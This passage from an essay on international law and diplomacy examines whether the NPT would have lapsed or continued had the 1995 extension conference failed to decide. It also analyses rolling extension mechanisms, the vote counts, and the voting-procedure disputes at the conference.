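This reconciles the two men, but it is a slightly strained reading of Fischer. Saying that the parties can end a treaty "after twenty-five years" naturally means that they can end it when the 25 years are up, not at some later date they choose. If Fischer meant that, he and Graham disagreed about the majority's powers, but the disagreement would have had little practical importance. Graham accepted that even a one-week extension was technically possible, so a majority set on ending the treaty would have had to wait only another week.

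In the case of a deadlock, Fischer's statement that a majority could put an end to the treaty supports Graham, if anything, more than his opponents. If ending the treaty takes a majority, a conference that cannot find a majority for anything has not ended it. Fischer did not draw this conclusion in the sentence that Graham quotes, and he may not have had a deadlock in mind. But that sentence does not support automatic lapse, because it describes an ending that a majority has chosen.

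### Who gained from each reading

The continuation reading suited the states that wanted a permanent treaty. Bunn counted among these the traditional allies of the West, former allies of the Soviet Union, 40 or more developing countries, and every nuclear-weapon state except China. If the treaty stayed in force after a deadlock, these states could have fallen short of a majority and still kept it. Their opponents would have had little to bargain with, since withholding their votes would have helped bring about an open-ended treaty.

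Under the lapse reading, the treaty's supporters would instead have needed 90 votes to save it, and every undecided government could have asked for something in return for its vote. Graham saw this danger. He wrote that some Third World governments were using the supposed expiry to press the nuclear-weapon states to cut their arsenals, while others objected to remaining "have-nots" for ever. He expected the pressure to start building at the 1990 review conference, along with the threat that the treaty would end if the nuclear-weapon states did not meet these demands.

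The undecided states wanted different things. Bunn listed an end to nuclear testing, an end to the production of material for weapons, further cuts in nuclear arsenals, and stronger promises not to attack states without nuclear weapons. By February 1995 Egypt was suggesting that it would not support indefinite extension unless Israel joined the treaty, according to the Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995). Despite its stand in 1968, Egypt now stood to gain from doubt about whether the treaty would continue. Its threat would have given it some leverage on either reading, however, because the supporters of indefinite extension wanted a clear decision and not just a treaty that was still in force.

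Japan, a United States ally, also bargained over its vote. Its prime minister publicly supported indefinite extension, but Bunn notes that its Atomic Energy Commission later made the country's vote depend on permission to continue separating and recycling plutonium.

The Non-Aligned Movement had the most to gain as a group. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), a record of a meeting of diplomats who had taken part in the 1995 conference, indicates that the movement included over half of the treaty's parties by then. If its members had voted together, they could have denied a majority to every option. On the lapse reading, they could therefore have threatened to end the treaty.

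Many of them could not have carried out this threat without harming themselves. Bunn thought that the treaty's main advantage for most non-aligned states was the assurance that their possible enemies would not seek nuclear weapons. A lapse would have released those enemies from the treaty too. Most countries also valued the easier access to nuclear supplies that came with membership. Bunn suggested that the supplier countries could reduce the temptation to end the treaty by announcing that they would keep their export restrictions even if it ended.

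Supporters of a long extension could also use the lapse reading, since the prospect of losing the treaty was a good argument for voting to keep it. Bunn opened his case for extension by warning of what would be lost, and Sutter with the possibility of extinction. A government that favored extension might therefore have had reason to tell undecided states that the treaty was in danger while telling hostile ones that blocking the vote would achieve nothing.

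Graham's employer wanted the treaty to last, and India wanted to replace it. These interests help to explain why people preferred different readings of Article X.2, but they do not show that either reading is mistaken.

Western governments also acted as though a deadlock could do harm. Barely half of the parties took part in the preparatory meeting of September 1994. According to Onderco and Nuti, this alarmed Western diplomats, whose regular counts showed that they did not yet have the votes for indefinite extension, and they stepped up their lobbying. This does not prove that they expected the treaty to lapse if they failed, because even a government convinced by Graham would have preferred a majority vote to a legal argument that many other parties might reject.

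## The points of law that divide the two readings

In December 1994 the *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* applied the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to Article X.2, but only for the case of a conference that chose one of the three options. Neither the opinion nor Graham worked out what the Convention's rules imply for a conference that chose nothing. On most points those rules favour the continuation reading, though less strongly than Graham suggested, and his version of that reading has a gap.

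### An end date, or only a date for a meeting

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty can end only under its own terms or the Convention's rules. The Convention's special grounds, such as a serious breach, do not cover a failed vote. A deadlock would not have amounted to the unanimous consent that Article 54 requires either, since most of the deadlocked states would probably have wanted to keep the treaty in some form. Supporters of the lapse reading therefore have to show that Article X.2, the only candidate in the NPT itself, sets an end date and not just a date for a meeting.

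Article X.2 contains no sentence ending the treaty after 25 years, so those who argue that it would have lapsed have to infer an ending from words such as "extended" and "additional". Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not rule out such an inference, but it requires them to establish that the treaty would have ended, while the other side arguably needs only to show that the wording is doubtful.

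Shaker quotes a related rule, Article 56, in his discussion of withdrawal. Under this rule, a state cannot renounce a treaty that has no provision on ending or leaving it, unless the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 56 does not govern this case, because the NPT has a withdrawal clause and the rule covers one state leaving, not the end of the whole treaty. Still, like Article 42, it fits lawyers' tendency to start from the assumption that a treaty continues when it has no provision on its own end.

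South Africa's lawyers made two statements that support the other side's view that the treaty would have lapsed. They placed the conference after "the expiry of the initial twenty-five years period". They also argued that under Article X.2 the parties could "decide whether the Treaty shall continue in force", which they explained as "a positive decision". If the treaty needed a positive decision to continue, it would have ended without one.

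Their quotation stops just before the word "indefinitely". The full sentence offers a choice between continuing indefinitely and an extension for a fixed period or periods, but the shortened version looks like a choice about whether to continue at all. The lawyers were also defending a voting procedure for rolling extensions, and they did not mention a deadlock. The passage shows little more than that competent government lawyers found it natural to think of continuation as something the parties had to vote for.

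Their explanation of the single fixed period is more useful to Graham. They thought the treaty would end with such a period because it made no provision for a second conference, whereas a conference was due to follow the first 25 years. This is a fair explanation of why the original period would not have ended the treaty automatically when a later fixed period would. But it applies only until the conference is over, because after a failed conference the parties would likewise have had an expired period and no further conference in prospect.

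The wording and Article 42 together moderately favour continuation, more clearly for the period before and during the conference than for the period after a failure to decide.

### Purpose and consent

If the wording doesn't settle what happens without a decision, a lawyer applying Article 31 of the Vienna Convention reads it in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context adds little. For instance, Article VIII.3 allows review conferences every five years without mentioning an end, but the drafters would have needed the same sentence for a treaty that a majority might extend.

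South Africa's lawyers argued from the treaty's purpose, relying on a principle of effectiveness under which an interpreter prefers the reading that makes a treaty most effective and useful. Article X.2 allows several fixed periods but does not explain how one leads to the next, so they used the principle to infer that the parties could vote at a review conference. The article also does not say what happens if the extension conference fails to decide. The same principle would imply that the treaty continues, because it can prevent the spread of nuclear weapons only while it is in force.

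But the lawyers warned of the "dangers of unauthorised treaty amendment through interpretation", and thought that an implied mechanism should go no further than necessary and should not infringe unduly on the parties' sovereignty. The most limited mechanism that would make sense of Article X.2 after a deadlock would keep the treaty in force while the parties keep trying to decide. Permanent continuation goes well beyond that. The argument from purpose is therefore strong for the weeks or months after a failed meeting and gets weaker as the years pass.

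The opposing argument is that a state had consented only to 25 years and to whatever a majority chose afterwards. The same principle of consent arose over amendments. The co-chairmen's drafts of August 1967 would have let a qualified majority amend the treaty for every party. According to Shaker, Romania objected that this abandoned the rule that states must agree to any international regulation that concerns them. The co-chairmen gave way in the drafts of 18 January 1968, so an amendment under Article VIII binds only the parties that ratify it.

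Article X.2 first appeared in those drafts. On the same day, the co-chairmen accepted that a majority could not change a state's obligations without its agreement, and proposed that a majority could prolong them. Article X.2 was therefore an exception to the rule that a state must agree to changes in its obligations, and it covers only a decision by a majority. A supporter of the lapse reading can argue that if no majority formed, that rule would apply, and a state would owe nothing beyond the 25 years it had accepted. This is probably the best legal argument for lapse.

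Its weakness is that it assumes what the states had accepted. A state that ratified the NPT agreed to the whole text, so if the text has no end date, that consent covers the years after 1995. Under the continuation reading, an unwilling state could also have withdrawn. Shaker thought that the withdrawal clause offered "in practice, a convenient way" for a party to free itself from its obligations, and not only in wartime. "Convenient" may be too strong for an emergency clause, but a determined government could have used it.

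Because these arguments leave the meaning uncertain, Article 32 allows the use of the preparatory work, in which the American and Egyptian statements of 1968 tend to support continuation. The other ground in Article 32, an absurd or unreasonable result, doesn't help either side much, since treaties that end after a fixed term and treaties that continue without one are both common. The arguments from purpose and the preparatory work together slightly outweigh the argument from consent, but a reasonable court could have decided otherwise.

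### Which provision a later majority could use

Graham qualified the continuation reading by adding that a majority could still agree on something else after a deadlock. But he wrote that the treaty's life beyond its first period "can only be decided at a conference of its parties", and Article X.2 provides for only one such conference. If that conference had met and failed to decide, a later majority would have needed another provision to act under.

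A review conference is the obvious candidate to set a date for ending the treaty, but its only task is to review how the treaty is working. Shaker complained that the drafters had removed much of its purpose by denying it authority over amendments. It would be odd if it could set an end date for a treaty it cannot amend.

South Africa's lawyers and Bunn would both have let a later review conference vote on whether to continue the treaty, and Graham allowed for meetings every 25 years to certify that it was working well. They all assumed that the 1995 conference had already chosen a rolling extension. Bunn wrote explicitly that a later conference could halt the renewals if the 1995 conference had authorised it to. A deadlocked 1995 conference would have given no such authorisation, because it would have made no decision.

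Amendment would not have given a simple majority control either, because some parties could veto it. It would also have set an end date only for the parties that ratified it. The remaining collective route, under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, required every party's consent.

The best way to strengthen Graham's position is to rely on the wording of Article X.2. It requires a conference "to decide", so a conference that has not decided has not finished its work. South Africa's lawyers considered a similar idea, that Article X.2 could "revitalise itself" at the end of a fixed period and let the parties choose again among the three options, but rejected it as too broad. They were discussing parties that had already chosen once, however. After a deadlock the parties would not have chosen at all, so it is easier to argue that they could try again.

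This argument would have been strongest if the conference had been suspended. *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a report by the British disarmament research group ACRONYM, describes suggestions from Libya, Syria and Egypt that the conference could be suspended until certain conditions were met, above all wider membership of the treaty. A resumed session would have been part of the same conference, with the same power to decide by majority. If the conference had formally closed, supporters of the argument would have had to treat a second meeting as a replacement for the first. South Africa's lawyers had written that "no further extension conferences can be held" under the treaty, and many governments would have agreed with them.

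If this repair fails, the continuation reading survives, but the treaty would have run on with no majority able to limit it. States could have left one by one, or ended it by unanimous consent. In practice, that would have been an indefinite extension without the vote that Article X.2 requires. The gap therefore lends some support to the lapse reading, mainly by making the objection from consent harder to answer, but that reading still lacks an end date for the treaty.

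### Sixty-seven days after the anniversary

The conference did not decide until 11 May 1995, 67 days after the treaty's 25th anniversary on 5 March. If the treaty had ended automatically on the anniversary, no state would have had any obligations under it during those 67 days.

No party seems to have acted on that view. Dhanapala and Rydell write that in April, just before the conference, the five nuclear-weapon states "laboured long and hard" to produce Security Council resolution 984, on security assurances for the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon parties. Such assurances would have had little point if the treaty had ended a month earlier. When the conference opened on 17 April, the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, welcomed the accession of 178 states.

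Representatives of 116 parties then spoke in the general debate. ACRONYM sorted their speeches by the extension each party preferred, and none of its categories was for parties that thought the treaty had ended. Even Libya and Syria, which would accept no extension unless Israel joined, suggested suspending the conference. That would have made little sense if they believed the treaty had already ended, because a suspension would only have prolonged its absence.

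After the decision on 11 May, twelve delegations explained their positions to the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference. Several disliked the result, but none claimed that the treaty had lapsed in March. Egypt said that it could not support indefinite extension, but also that the treaty had "been in force for 25 years" and that Egypt was committed to it. Syria said that it had been faithful to its commitments for the same period. Nigeria's statement is the most telling, because in 1988 its representative had spoken of the treaty expiring in 1995. In 1995 Nigeria said that it was second to none in carrying out its obligations, and promised to go on cooperating.

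Algeria came closest to the lapse reading when it said that it had joined a few months earlier, when the validity of the treaty "was nearing expiration". This was a party's formal statement at the conference itself, so it deserves more weight than a passing phrase in a speech about something else. But Algeria was describing what lay ahead when it joined, before the anniversary, and did not suggest that the treaty had since expired.

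The wording of the decision fits this conduct. The conference decided that the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely" and affirmed the need for "continued implementation" of the review provisions (United Nations, 1995). The first phrase comes from Article X.2, so it is weak evidence by itself. But if the delegates had thought that the treaty had ended in March, they would have needed to revive it and to cover the weeks between its end and their decision, and they did not try to do either.

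This counts as later practice under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, because governments with very different interests all behaved as though the treaty was still in force. It is strong evidence that the treaty did not lapse automatically on 5 March. A government's private belief to the contrary would carry little legal weight if it affected neither the government's conduct nor its public statements.

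The same conduct is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if the conference had failed. The parties were still waiting for a decision, and on either reading they had every reason to keep to the treaty in the meantime. They reached a decision on 11 May, so the situation never arose.

The 67 days still weaken the lapse reading slightly, because its supporters can then argue only that the treaty would have ended when a failed conference closed. Article 42 requires them to find the ending in the treaty, so they would have been inferring both the ending and its date.

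### How the parties could have settled it

The simplest solution was for the parties to agree before the conference on what Article X.2 meant. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives weight to an agreement on interpretation made after the treaty, and such an agreement can be much less formal than an amendment. But the parties as a whole have to agree, and a majority could not have imposed its reading on the rest. Any government that benefited from the doubt could therefore have preserved it by objecting.

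South Africa's lawyers came closest to proposing this. They wrote that if all the parties accepted their interpretation of the rolling extension, the Vienna Convention would allow it. They relied on the rule about later practice, although the rule about later agreements seems to fit better. Their suggestion concerned how one fixed period could follow another, and they did not propose an agreed answer for what would happen if the conference failed.

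The parties had time to agree on what a deadlock would mean. They held four preparatory sessions between May 1993 and January 1995, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1995). Dhanapala and Rydell write that these sessions settled the agenda, the officers, the sharing of costs, the background papers and nearly all the rules of procedure. The only rule they describe as unresolved was whether the vote on extension would be secret. They do not mention any attempt to agree on the effect of a deadlock. This is not very surprising, since governments campaigning for a majority had little reason to draw attention to what would happen if they did not get one.

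A second possibility was an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to a court, but under Article 96 of the UN Charter the General Assembly may ask the Court for an opinion on any legal question. The extension conference could not ask for one itself, so the parties would have had to go through the Assembly, where states outside the treaty, including India, also had a vote.

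In December 1994, four months before the conference, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) is dated 8 July 1996, almost 14 months after the extension decision. At that pace, the Assembly would have had to request an opinion on Article X.2 by about the autumn of 1993 to receive it in time.

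Graham wrote in 1989, early enough to seek an advisory opinion before the 1995 conference, but did not suggest going to the International Court of Justice. Neither did Bunn or South Africa's lawyers. No UN body ever asked the Court about Article X.2, though a government may have raised the idea privately. An advisory opinion would not have bound the parties, but it would probably have carried great weight with them, which may be one reason why neither camp wanted to risk an unfavourable answer.

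The indefinite extension left the question unresolved. If the conference had failed, and there had been no agreement or opinion, only later practice could have settled it. If the parties had gone on accepting inspections, reporting to the IAEA and attending reviews, the continuation reading would have become harder to dispute each year. But a single government that declared itself free of the treaty could have reopened the question.

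## Whether a fixed-period or rolling extension would have had an end date

A majority vote in 1995 would have kept the treaty in force, but it might not have settled when the treaty would end. Indefinite extension clearly meant no end date. The other options were harder to interpret, because Article X.2 does not explain how one fixed period would lead to the next, or whether the parties could meet again to renew the treaty when a period ran out.

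This problem could easily have arisen. According to the Acronym Institute, the most likely outcomes before the conference seemed to be indefinite extension by majority vote and a 25-year rolling extension by consensus.

### What the plural "periods" adds

Bunn noted that two 25-year periods last as long as one 50-year period. The *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* added that an unlimited number of periods would have the same effect as indefinite extension. Read literally, then, the third option, a series of fixed periods, always duplicates either a single fixed period or indefinite extension.

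The lawyers did not believe the drafters had intended this, because the clause lists "indefinitely", "period" and "periods" side by side. Extension by "periods" differs from indefinite extension only if something that could end the treaty has to happen between one period and the next.

Bunn had already reached a similar conclusion with Charles Van Doren, another American arms control specialist, in two studies, *Options for Extension of the NPT* (1991) and *Two Options for the 1995 NPT Extension Conference Revisited* (1992). Bunn restated it in 1994. Bunn and Van Doren traced the plural "periods" to Italy's proposal for renewable terms. In their view, the conference could choose a series of fixed periods, each following the last automatically unless a later conference stopped the series.

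On this interpretation, the three options differ. A single period of 50 years from 1995 would have run until 2045 whatever the parties thought of it. Two periods of 25 years, with a chance to stop after the first, could have ended in 2020. An indefinite extension would have given a majority no chance to end the treaty. According to South Africa's lawyers, it would then have ended only if every party withdrew or all of them agreed to terminate it. With 178 parties, ending a rolling extension would have taken 90 votes and ending an indefinite one 178.

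The plural in "period or periods" was probably deliberate, because the American and Soviet drafters had seen Italy's proposal for successive terms when they wrote the clause. Without that history, the plural would be weak evidence for a renewal procedure, since lawyers may write such phrases out of habit, as when a lease mentions a "tenant or tenants".

The negotiating record is less helpful on how the periods would connect. South Africa's lawyers also began from the Italian proposal, but they stressed that the drafters had deleted automatic extension and put a conference in its place, which fits rather badly with an automatically renewing series of periods. Bunn would presumably answer that the drafters removed automatic renewal only at the end of the first 25 years, and left the 1995 conference free to bring it back for later periods.

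### Two years to force a test ban

A fixed period might have been impossible to prolong without some arrangement for renewal. Bunn illustrated the danger with the non-aligned proposal to extend the treaty for two years to force a nuclear test ban. Under that proposal, another extension conference would have met in 1997 to decide on a further extension, assuming governments had agreed on a ban in the meantime.

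Citing the 1991 study, Bunn warned that the treaty could instead end in 1997. The 1995 conference would have used up the parties' power to extend the treaty, and nobody could be sure that a second conference would have it. Article X.2 also supports him because it sets the conference 25 years after the treaty's entry into force, which happens only once.

If Bunn was right, the treaty would have ended even if the proposal had worked. If the nuclear-weapon states had given in and agreed to a test ban in 1996, the non-aligned states would have wanted to reward them with a long extension, but might have had no legal way to vote for one in 1997.

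The parties would have had other ways to rescue the treaty, but none was reliable. They could have tried to amend it, but two years would have been very little time, and a single nuclear-weapon state could have blocked the amendment. They could also have agreed that Article X.2 allowed a second conference. If nearly all of them had attended in 1997 and voted to continue, most would probably have gone on observing the treaty. But a government that wanted nuclear weapons could plausibly have argued that the treaty had expired and that it no longer needed to give notice of withdrawal or explain itself to the Security Council.

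Bunn suggested a safer way for the non-aligned states to keep their leverage by choosing a series of periods that a later conference could halt. In his view, the later meeting would not count as a second extension conference, because the 1995 conference would already have made the basic decision to extend the treaty. Bunn had 25-year periods in mind, but Article X.2 does not require equal periods. The advocates of a test ban could have asked for a first period of two years, followed by longer ones unless a majority stopped the series in 1997. Because ending the treaty would have required a majority vote, this would have put less pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, but the treaty could not have ended by accident.

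A very short extension would also have raised the question of when the period started. An "additional" period most naturally begins when the first 25 years end, on 5 March 1995. If the conference had adopted Graham's one-week extension on 11 May and counted from the anniversary, the treaty would have expired on 12 March, two months before the vote. The starting date would hardly have mattered for a 25-year extension, but a conference that chose a few weeks or months would have had to specify it.

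### Negative and positive mechanisms

South Africa's lawyers agreed with Bunn that the treaty would expire at the end of a single fixed period, and they rejected the idea that Article X.2 could be revived for a second conference. They thought the parties should consider the treaty's purpose and practical matters such as IAEA safeguards when choosing the length of the period. They added that compromise and political will would ultimately determine the outcome.

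For successive fixed periods, the lawyers relied on the review conferences held every five years. A conference near the end of one period could decide whether the next should begin. They argued that this fitted both the treaty's practice of regular review and the idea in Article X.2 that a majority should decide how long the treaty lasts.

A 25-year period starting in 1995 would have ended in 2020, and a 15-year period in 2010, both years when a review conference was due. A two-year period would have ended in 1997, when no review was due. Since later reviews took place only if a majority of the parties asked for them, a decision to extend the treaty in this way would also have needed to provide for the meeting.

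The lawyers thought that the review conference could work in either of two ways. With a negative mechanism, each period follows the last automatically unless the parties vote to stop. With a positive mechanism, the next period begins only if a majority of the parties votes for it. In his article for the Arms Control Association, Jean du Preez, a member of the South African delegation in 1995, calls the negative mechanism a "green light" and the positive mechanism a "red light".

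The two mechanisms give the same result when most governments feel strongly, but they can give different results when many are undecided or absent. Suppose that, of 178 parties, 85 want the treaty to continue, 20 want it to end, and 73 abstain or are absent. Under a positive mechanism, the treaty ends because its supporters are five votes short of the 90 they need. Under a negative mechanism, it continues for another full period because its opponents are 70 votes short.

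A positive mechanism would therefore have given much more leverage to states that were unhappy about disarmament. They could have ended the treaty by withholding enough votes for its renewal, without persuading others to end it. At the end of each period, the treaty would also again have been in danger of lapsing because the parties could not agree. This danger was plausible after the failed reviews of 1980 and 1990.

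South Africa's lawyers considered both mechanisms lawful and left the choice to the politicians, but the positive mechanism looks more open to challenge. The lawyers had ruled out a second extension conference, and a meeting whose approval the treaty needs to continue looks very much like one. They could answer that the later meeting could only accept or refuse a period the 1995 conference had already approved, and could not choose a new duration. But Bunn's defence, that the basic decision to extend had already been made, works much better for a negative mechanism.

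The negative mechanism also has a weakness. If the 1995 conference had no power to end the treaty immediately, as Graham argued, it is not obvious how it could give that power to a later conference. The best reply is that the later conference would only prevent the next period from starting. The treaty would then end when the current period ran out, as it would after a single fixed period.

### How South Africa's opinion turned into a supposed position

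Many delegates thought the positive mechanism was South Africa's policy. Du Preez writes in his Arms Control Association article that they were mistaken, because the government had not yet considered its position when its officials presented the opinion in January 1995. The opinion states no preference between the mechanisms.

The mistake was understandable, since South African officials did like the idea. In February a memorandum to the foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, recommended rolling periods of 15 years with a positive vote between them. Nzo never formally approved it. ACRONYM instead reported that South Africa sought support among the non-aligned states for 25-year periods and regarded anything shorter as too unstable. Du Preez is the better source for the memorandum, because he was the ministry's desk officer for the NPT and ACRONYM relied on unnamed sources. But the officials may well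 have discussed a longer period with other governments than they recommended to their minister.

They also described the option as extending the treaty "in perpetuity", to distinguish it from indefinite extension. Some delegates understandably thought the two meant the same thing. The phrase was a poor description, because the treaty would have ended the first time a majority failed to renew it.

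By April the government had decided to support indefinite extension. According to the summary in FAS's *1995 Review and Extension Conference*, Nzo treated a fixed-period extension as a way of terminating the treaty in his speech to the conference, and said that this was unacceptable. His view that such an extension would end the treaty was consistent with the legal opinion, at least for a single period.

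### Other ways to link the periods

Graham had suggested in 1989 that the conference could extend the treaty for an unlimited succession of 25-year periods, "provided that" the parties met every 25 years to certify that it was working well and should continue. This seems to be a positive mechanism, but Graham did not say what would happen if the parties met and did not certify this. The certification requirement also fits poorly with his view that the conference could not attach new substantive conditions to an extension. Requiring a meeting is only procedural, but requiring the treaty to be working well comes closer to a substantive condition, especially for governments that thought the nuclear-weapon states were neglecting disarmament.

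Venezuela's ambassador, Adolfo Taylhardat, devised another proposal, which Kenya also supported. According to ACRONYM, the whole treaty would roll over for 25 years, and then a second review and extension conference in 2020 would choose again among the same three options: making the treaty permanent, rolling it over once more, or setting a final period after which it would end. South Africa's lawyers had rejected this revival of Article X.2, and ACRONYM reports that some international lawyers considered it outside the legal options. If it was lawful, the original problem would have recurred in 2020, since Article X.2 would still have had no provision for a conference that decided nothing.

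Only Nigeria supported a single fixed period in the general debate, but it also asked that the treaty "should not lapse at the end of the fixed period". ACRONYM points out that this contradicted most legal interpretations, including Nigeria's own. Nigeria evidently wanted a deadline for the nuclear-weapon states without the treaty ending at that point. A rolling extension could have provided something like that, but a single fixed period could not, unless the parties found another lawful way to renew the treaty.

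The table compares the options on the most common legal interpretations:

| Option | When the treaty ends | Who can stop or renew it | Effect of a deadlock at the end of a period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indefinite extension | No end date | All the parties together can end it | None, because there are no periods |
| Single fixed period | When the period runs out | A majority probably cannot renew it | The treaty ends |
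| Set number of periods with no vote between them | When the last period runs out | A majority probably cannot stop it early or renew it | None between periods, and the treaty ends after the last |
| Rolling extension with a negative mechanism | At the end of a period, if a majority has voted to stop | A majority can stop it | The next period begins |
| Rolling extension with a positive mechanism | At the end of the first period that a majority does not renew | A majority can renew it | The treaty ends |
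| Graham's certifying meeting | Probably when the parties fail to certify it | The parties, by a vote Graham did not specify | Not stated, but probably the treaty ends |
| Venezuela's rollover | Depends on what the next conference chooses | A majority chooses again among the three options | The same doubt as in 1995 |

### What Indonesia's proposal provided

The rolling extension formally proposed to the conference was a draft decision, numbered L.3, from Indonesia and a group of like-minded non-aligned states. InDepthNews' *25 Years After the Indefinite Extension of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* describes its terms. The treaty would continue for rolling fixed periods of 25 years, each ending with a review and extension conference that would carry out an "effective and comprehensive review" of how the treaty was working. The treaty would then continue for the next 25 years unless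 a majority of the parties decided otherwise at that conference.

This was a negative mechanism. ACRONYM also describes it that way and says it was in effect the Bunn and Van Doren option. ACRONYM found the result somewhat ironic because South Africa had earlier argued for a positive mechanism, which would have been considerably tougher on the nuclear-weapon states.

Unlike Article X.2, L.3 specified what would happen if a conference reached no decision. Under L.3, if the 2020 conference had met and deadlocked, the treaty would have continued until 2045. The same should have been true if the conference had never met, since no majority could then have decided otherwise.

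L.3 was also milder than what Indonesia had originally wanted. Indonesia's earlier version would have required the nuclear-weapon states to reach specific agreements at set times, leading to the complete elimination of their weapons. These commitments would have been part of the extension decision or set out in separate binding agreements. By Graham's argument, making the extension depend on such commitments would have required an amendment. It would also have added another possible end date, because someone would have had to decide what happened to the treaty if the nuclear-weapon states missed a target. L.3 contained no such conditions.

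Under L.3, the 1995 conference would have approved the whole series of periods, and each later "review and extension conference" could only have interrupted that series. The name could still have caused trouble, because there were doubts about whether a second extension conference was legal. That objection would have been largely about the title, and the sponsors could have met it by giving the task to the ordinary review conference due in the same year.

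The words "decided otherwise" were a more serious source of uncertainty. They clearly allowed a majority to stop the next period from starting, in which case the treaty would have ended when the current period did. It is less clear whether a majority in 2020 could have chosen a five-year period instead, or made the treaty permanent. If it could, the conference would have had nearly the same choice as in 1995, and anyone who thought Article X.2 allowed only one such choice would have objected. The safer interpretation is that later conferences could only let the series continue or stop it.

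Malaysia, one of the sponsors of L.3, told the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference that the proposal would "in effect" have provided indefinite extension, while giving the parties a legal basis to go on reviewing how well the nuclear-weapon states were keeping their promises. Bunn had recommended a similar series of extension periods for much the same reasons. But Article VIII.3 already gave the parties a legal basis for reviews. L.3 would also have let a majority end the treaty if it was dissatisfied with the results.

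This power to end the treaty would have been difficult to use. The first opportunity would have come in 2020, 25 years after the vote, and the reviews before then could not have ended the treaty. Based on the 1995 membership, opponents would have needed 90 votes to end it, whether or not its supporters voted.

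## How the 1995 conference could have ended without a majority

The supporters of indefinite extension could not show 90 votes on paper until shortly before the deadline for proposals on 5 May 1995. For most of the conference, the parties had also not agreed on a voting procedure. Ending without a decision was therefore a real possibility, though it became much less likely in the final week.

### Counting the votes, 1993 to 1995

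In February 1993, about 30 specialists discussed the conference at a workshop held by Harvard University and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *Preparation for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Extension Conference in 1995* (Chrzanowski, 1993) summarises their discussion. They expected the treaty to have 165 parties by 1995, so a decision would need 83 votes. They counted about 45 strong supporters, mostly industrialised states and close American allies. The other 38 votes would have to come from developing countries. The specialists thought this was feasible, but that extending the treaty for a series of fixed periods might win much broader support.

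By late 1993, the surveys that Bunn reported showed about 80 supporters, six short of the 86 votes needed for a majority of the 170 parties he expected. Supporters' absences would have widened that gap, because the majority was of all parties, whether or not they attended. If 80% of the parties had attended, 136 states would have been present, and 86 votes would have been 63% of them. If the 80 supporters had attended at the same rate, they would have cast only 64 votes, 22 short of a majority.

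If attendance had been as poor as at the third preparatory meeting in September 1994, the conference might even have lacked a quorum, since half of the eventual 178 parties is 89. Supporters of indefinite extension were also recruiting new parties, as Dhanapala and Rydell describe, which raised the number of votes they needed. Between the end of 1993 and the conference, membership grew from 162 to 178 and the required majority from 82 to 90. Recruitment therefore helped only if more than half of the new parties came to New York and voted for indefinite extension.

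In the general debate, 78 of the 116 speakers explicitly supported indefinite extension, by ACRONYM's count. Three of them did so grudgingly, including Guyana, which said only that it was "not opposed". Another 18 speakers stated no preference. The supporters needed 12 more votes for a majority, and 59 states at the conference had not spoken. Some of those had already committed themselves to indefinite extension elsewhere, which convinced Dhanapala that a majority existed.

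Western governments and Russia wanted firmer evidence of support than speeches, and according to Onderco and Nuti, these governments had decided to demonstrate it with a resolution whose sponsors would then vote for it. Canada circulated the text, a single sentence extending the treaty indefinitely. By the middle of the third week it still had fewer than 90 sponsors. ACRONYM reports that Sweden and New Zealand were among the supporters who delayed signing. Some states disliked the secrecy, since Canada was rumoured to show the full list of sponsors only to governments that had signed. Others worried that Canada's allies would use the list to cut short the talks on disarmament commitments.

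| Date | Measure of support | Number | Majority needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1993 | Strong supporters of the treaty, by the workshop's estimate | About 45 | 83 of 165 expected parties |
| Late 1993 | Parties preferring indefinite extension, in the surveys Bunn reported | About 80 | 86 of 170 expected parties |
| 18–25 April 1995 | Speakers for indefinite extension in the general debate | 78 | 90 of 178 parties |
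| About 3 May 1995 | Sponsors of Canada's proposal | Fewer than 90 | 90 of 178 parties |
| 5 May 1995 | Sponsors of Canada's proposal | 104 | 90 of 178 parties |

These figures measure different things, so they do not show a steady rise in support. The last one is the best evidence that indefinite extension would have won a vote. But diplomats who met in 2018 to discuss the conference thought the sponsors would not have honoured their signatures without some concessions, according to Onderco and Nuti. If 15 sponsors had defected and nobody had replaced them, the proposal would have failed. However, South Africa and some other supporters never signed the proposal, so the real margin was probably wider.

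### The unfinished voting rules

At the third preparatory meeting, Iran asked how the conference would make its decision, in what order it would consider rival proposals, and how the search for consensus related to a majority vote. Western states resisted these questions because they did not want to encourage the idea that there were several valid options. The questions were legitimate, as ACRONYM said, because with several proposals and no agreed way of choosing between them, the conference could have deadlocked over procedure before it voted on anything.

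The order of voting could have decided the result. If the conference had voted yes or no on each proposal in turn, a state could have supported every text it found acceptable, and indefinite extension might have passed before anyone voted on an alternative. Some governments proposed a snap vote in the first week. The non-aligned states, which Indonesia coordinated, prevented this by winning agreement to a simultaneous ballot, according to Dhanapala and Rydell. Each state would choose one proposal from a ballot paper that listed them all.

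Delegates then argued about whether to start eliminating proposals after the first ballot or the second. Many governments were thought to favour a 25-year rolling extension as their second choice, and if it dropped out after the first ballot, they could not switch to it later. The conference eventually adopted a rule that eliminated the proposal with the fewest votes if no proposal won a majority, starting with the first ballot.

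The main dispute was over whether the ballot should be secret. Most non-aligned states wanted secrecy to protect governments from pressure by the United States, France and others. Western states and Russia wanted a roll-call vote, and US Vice President Al Gore told the conference that a secret ballot would undermine "the democratic spirit". The two sides failed to settle this at a special meeting on 14 and 15 April, just before the conference opened. One suggested compromise was to keep every ballot confidential except the last. Some non-aligned delegates proposed voting on whether the ballot should be secret, but the Western side refused. ACRONYM suspected that the Western side was not entirely confident of winning.

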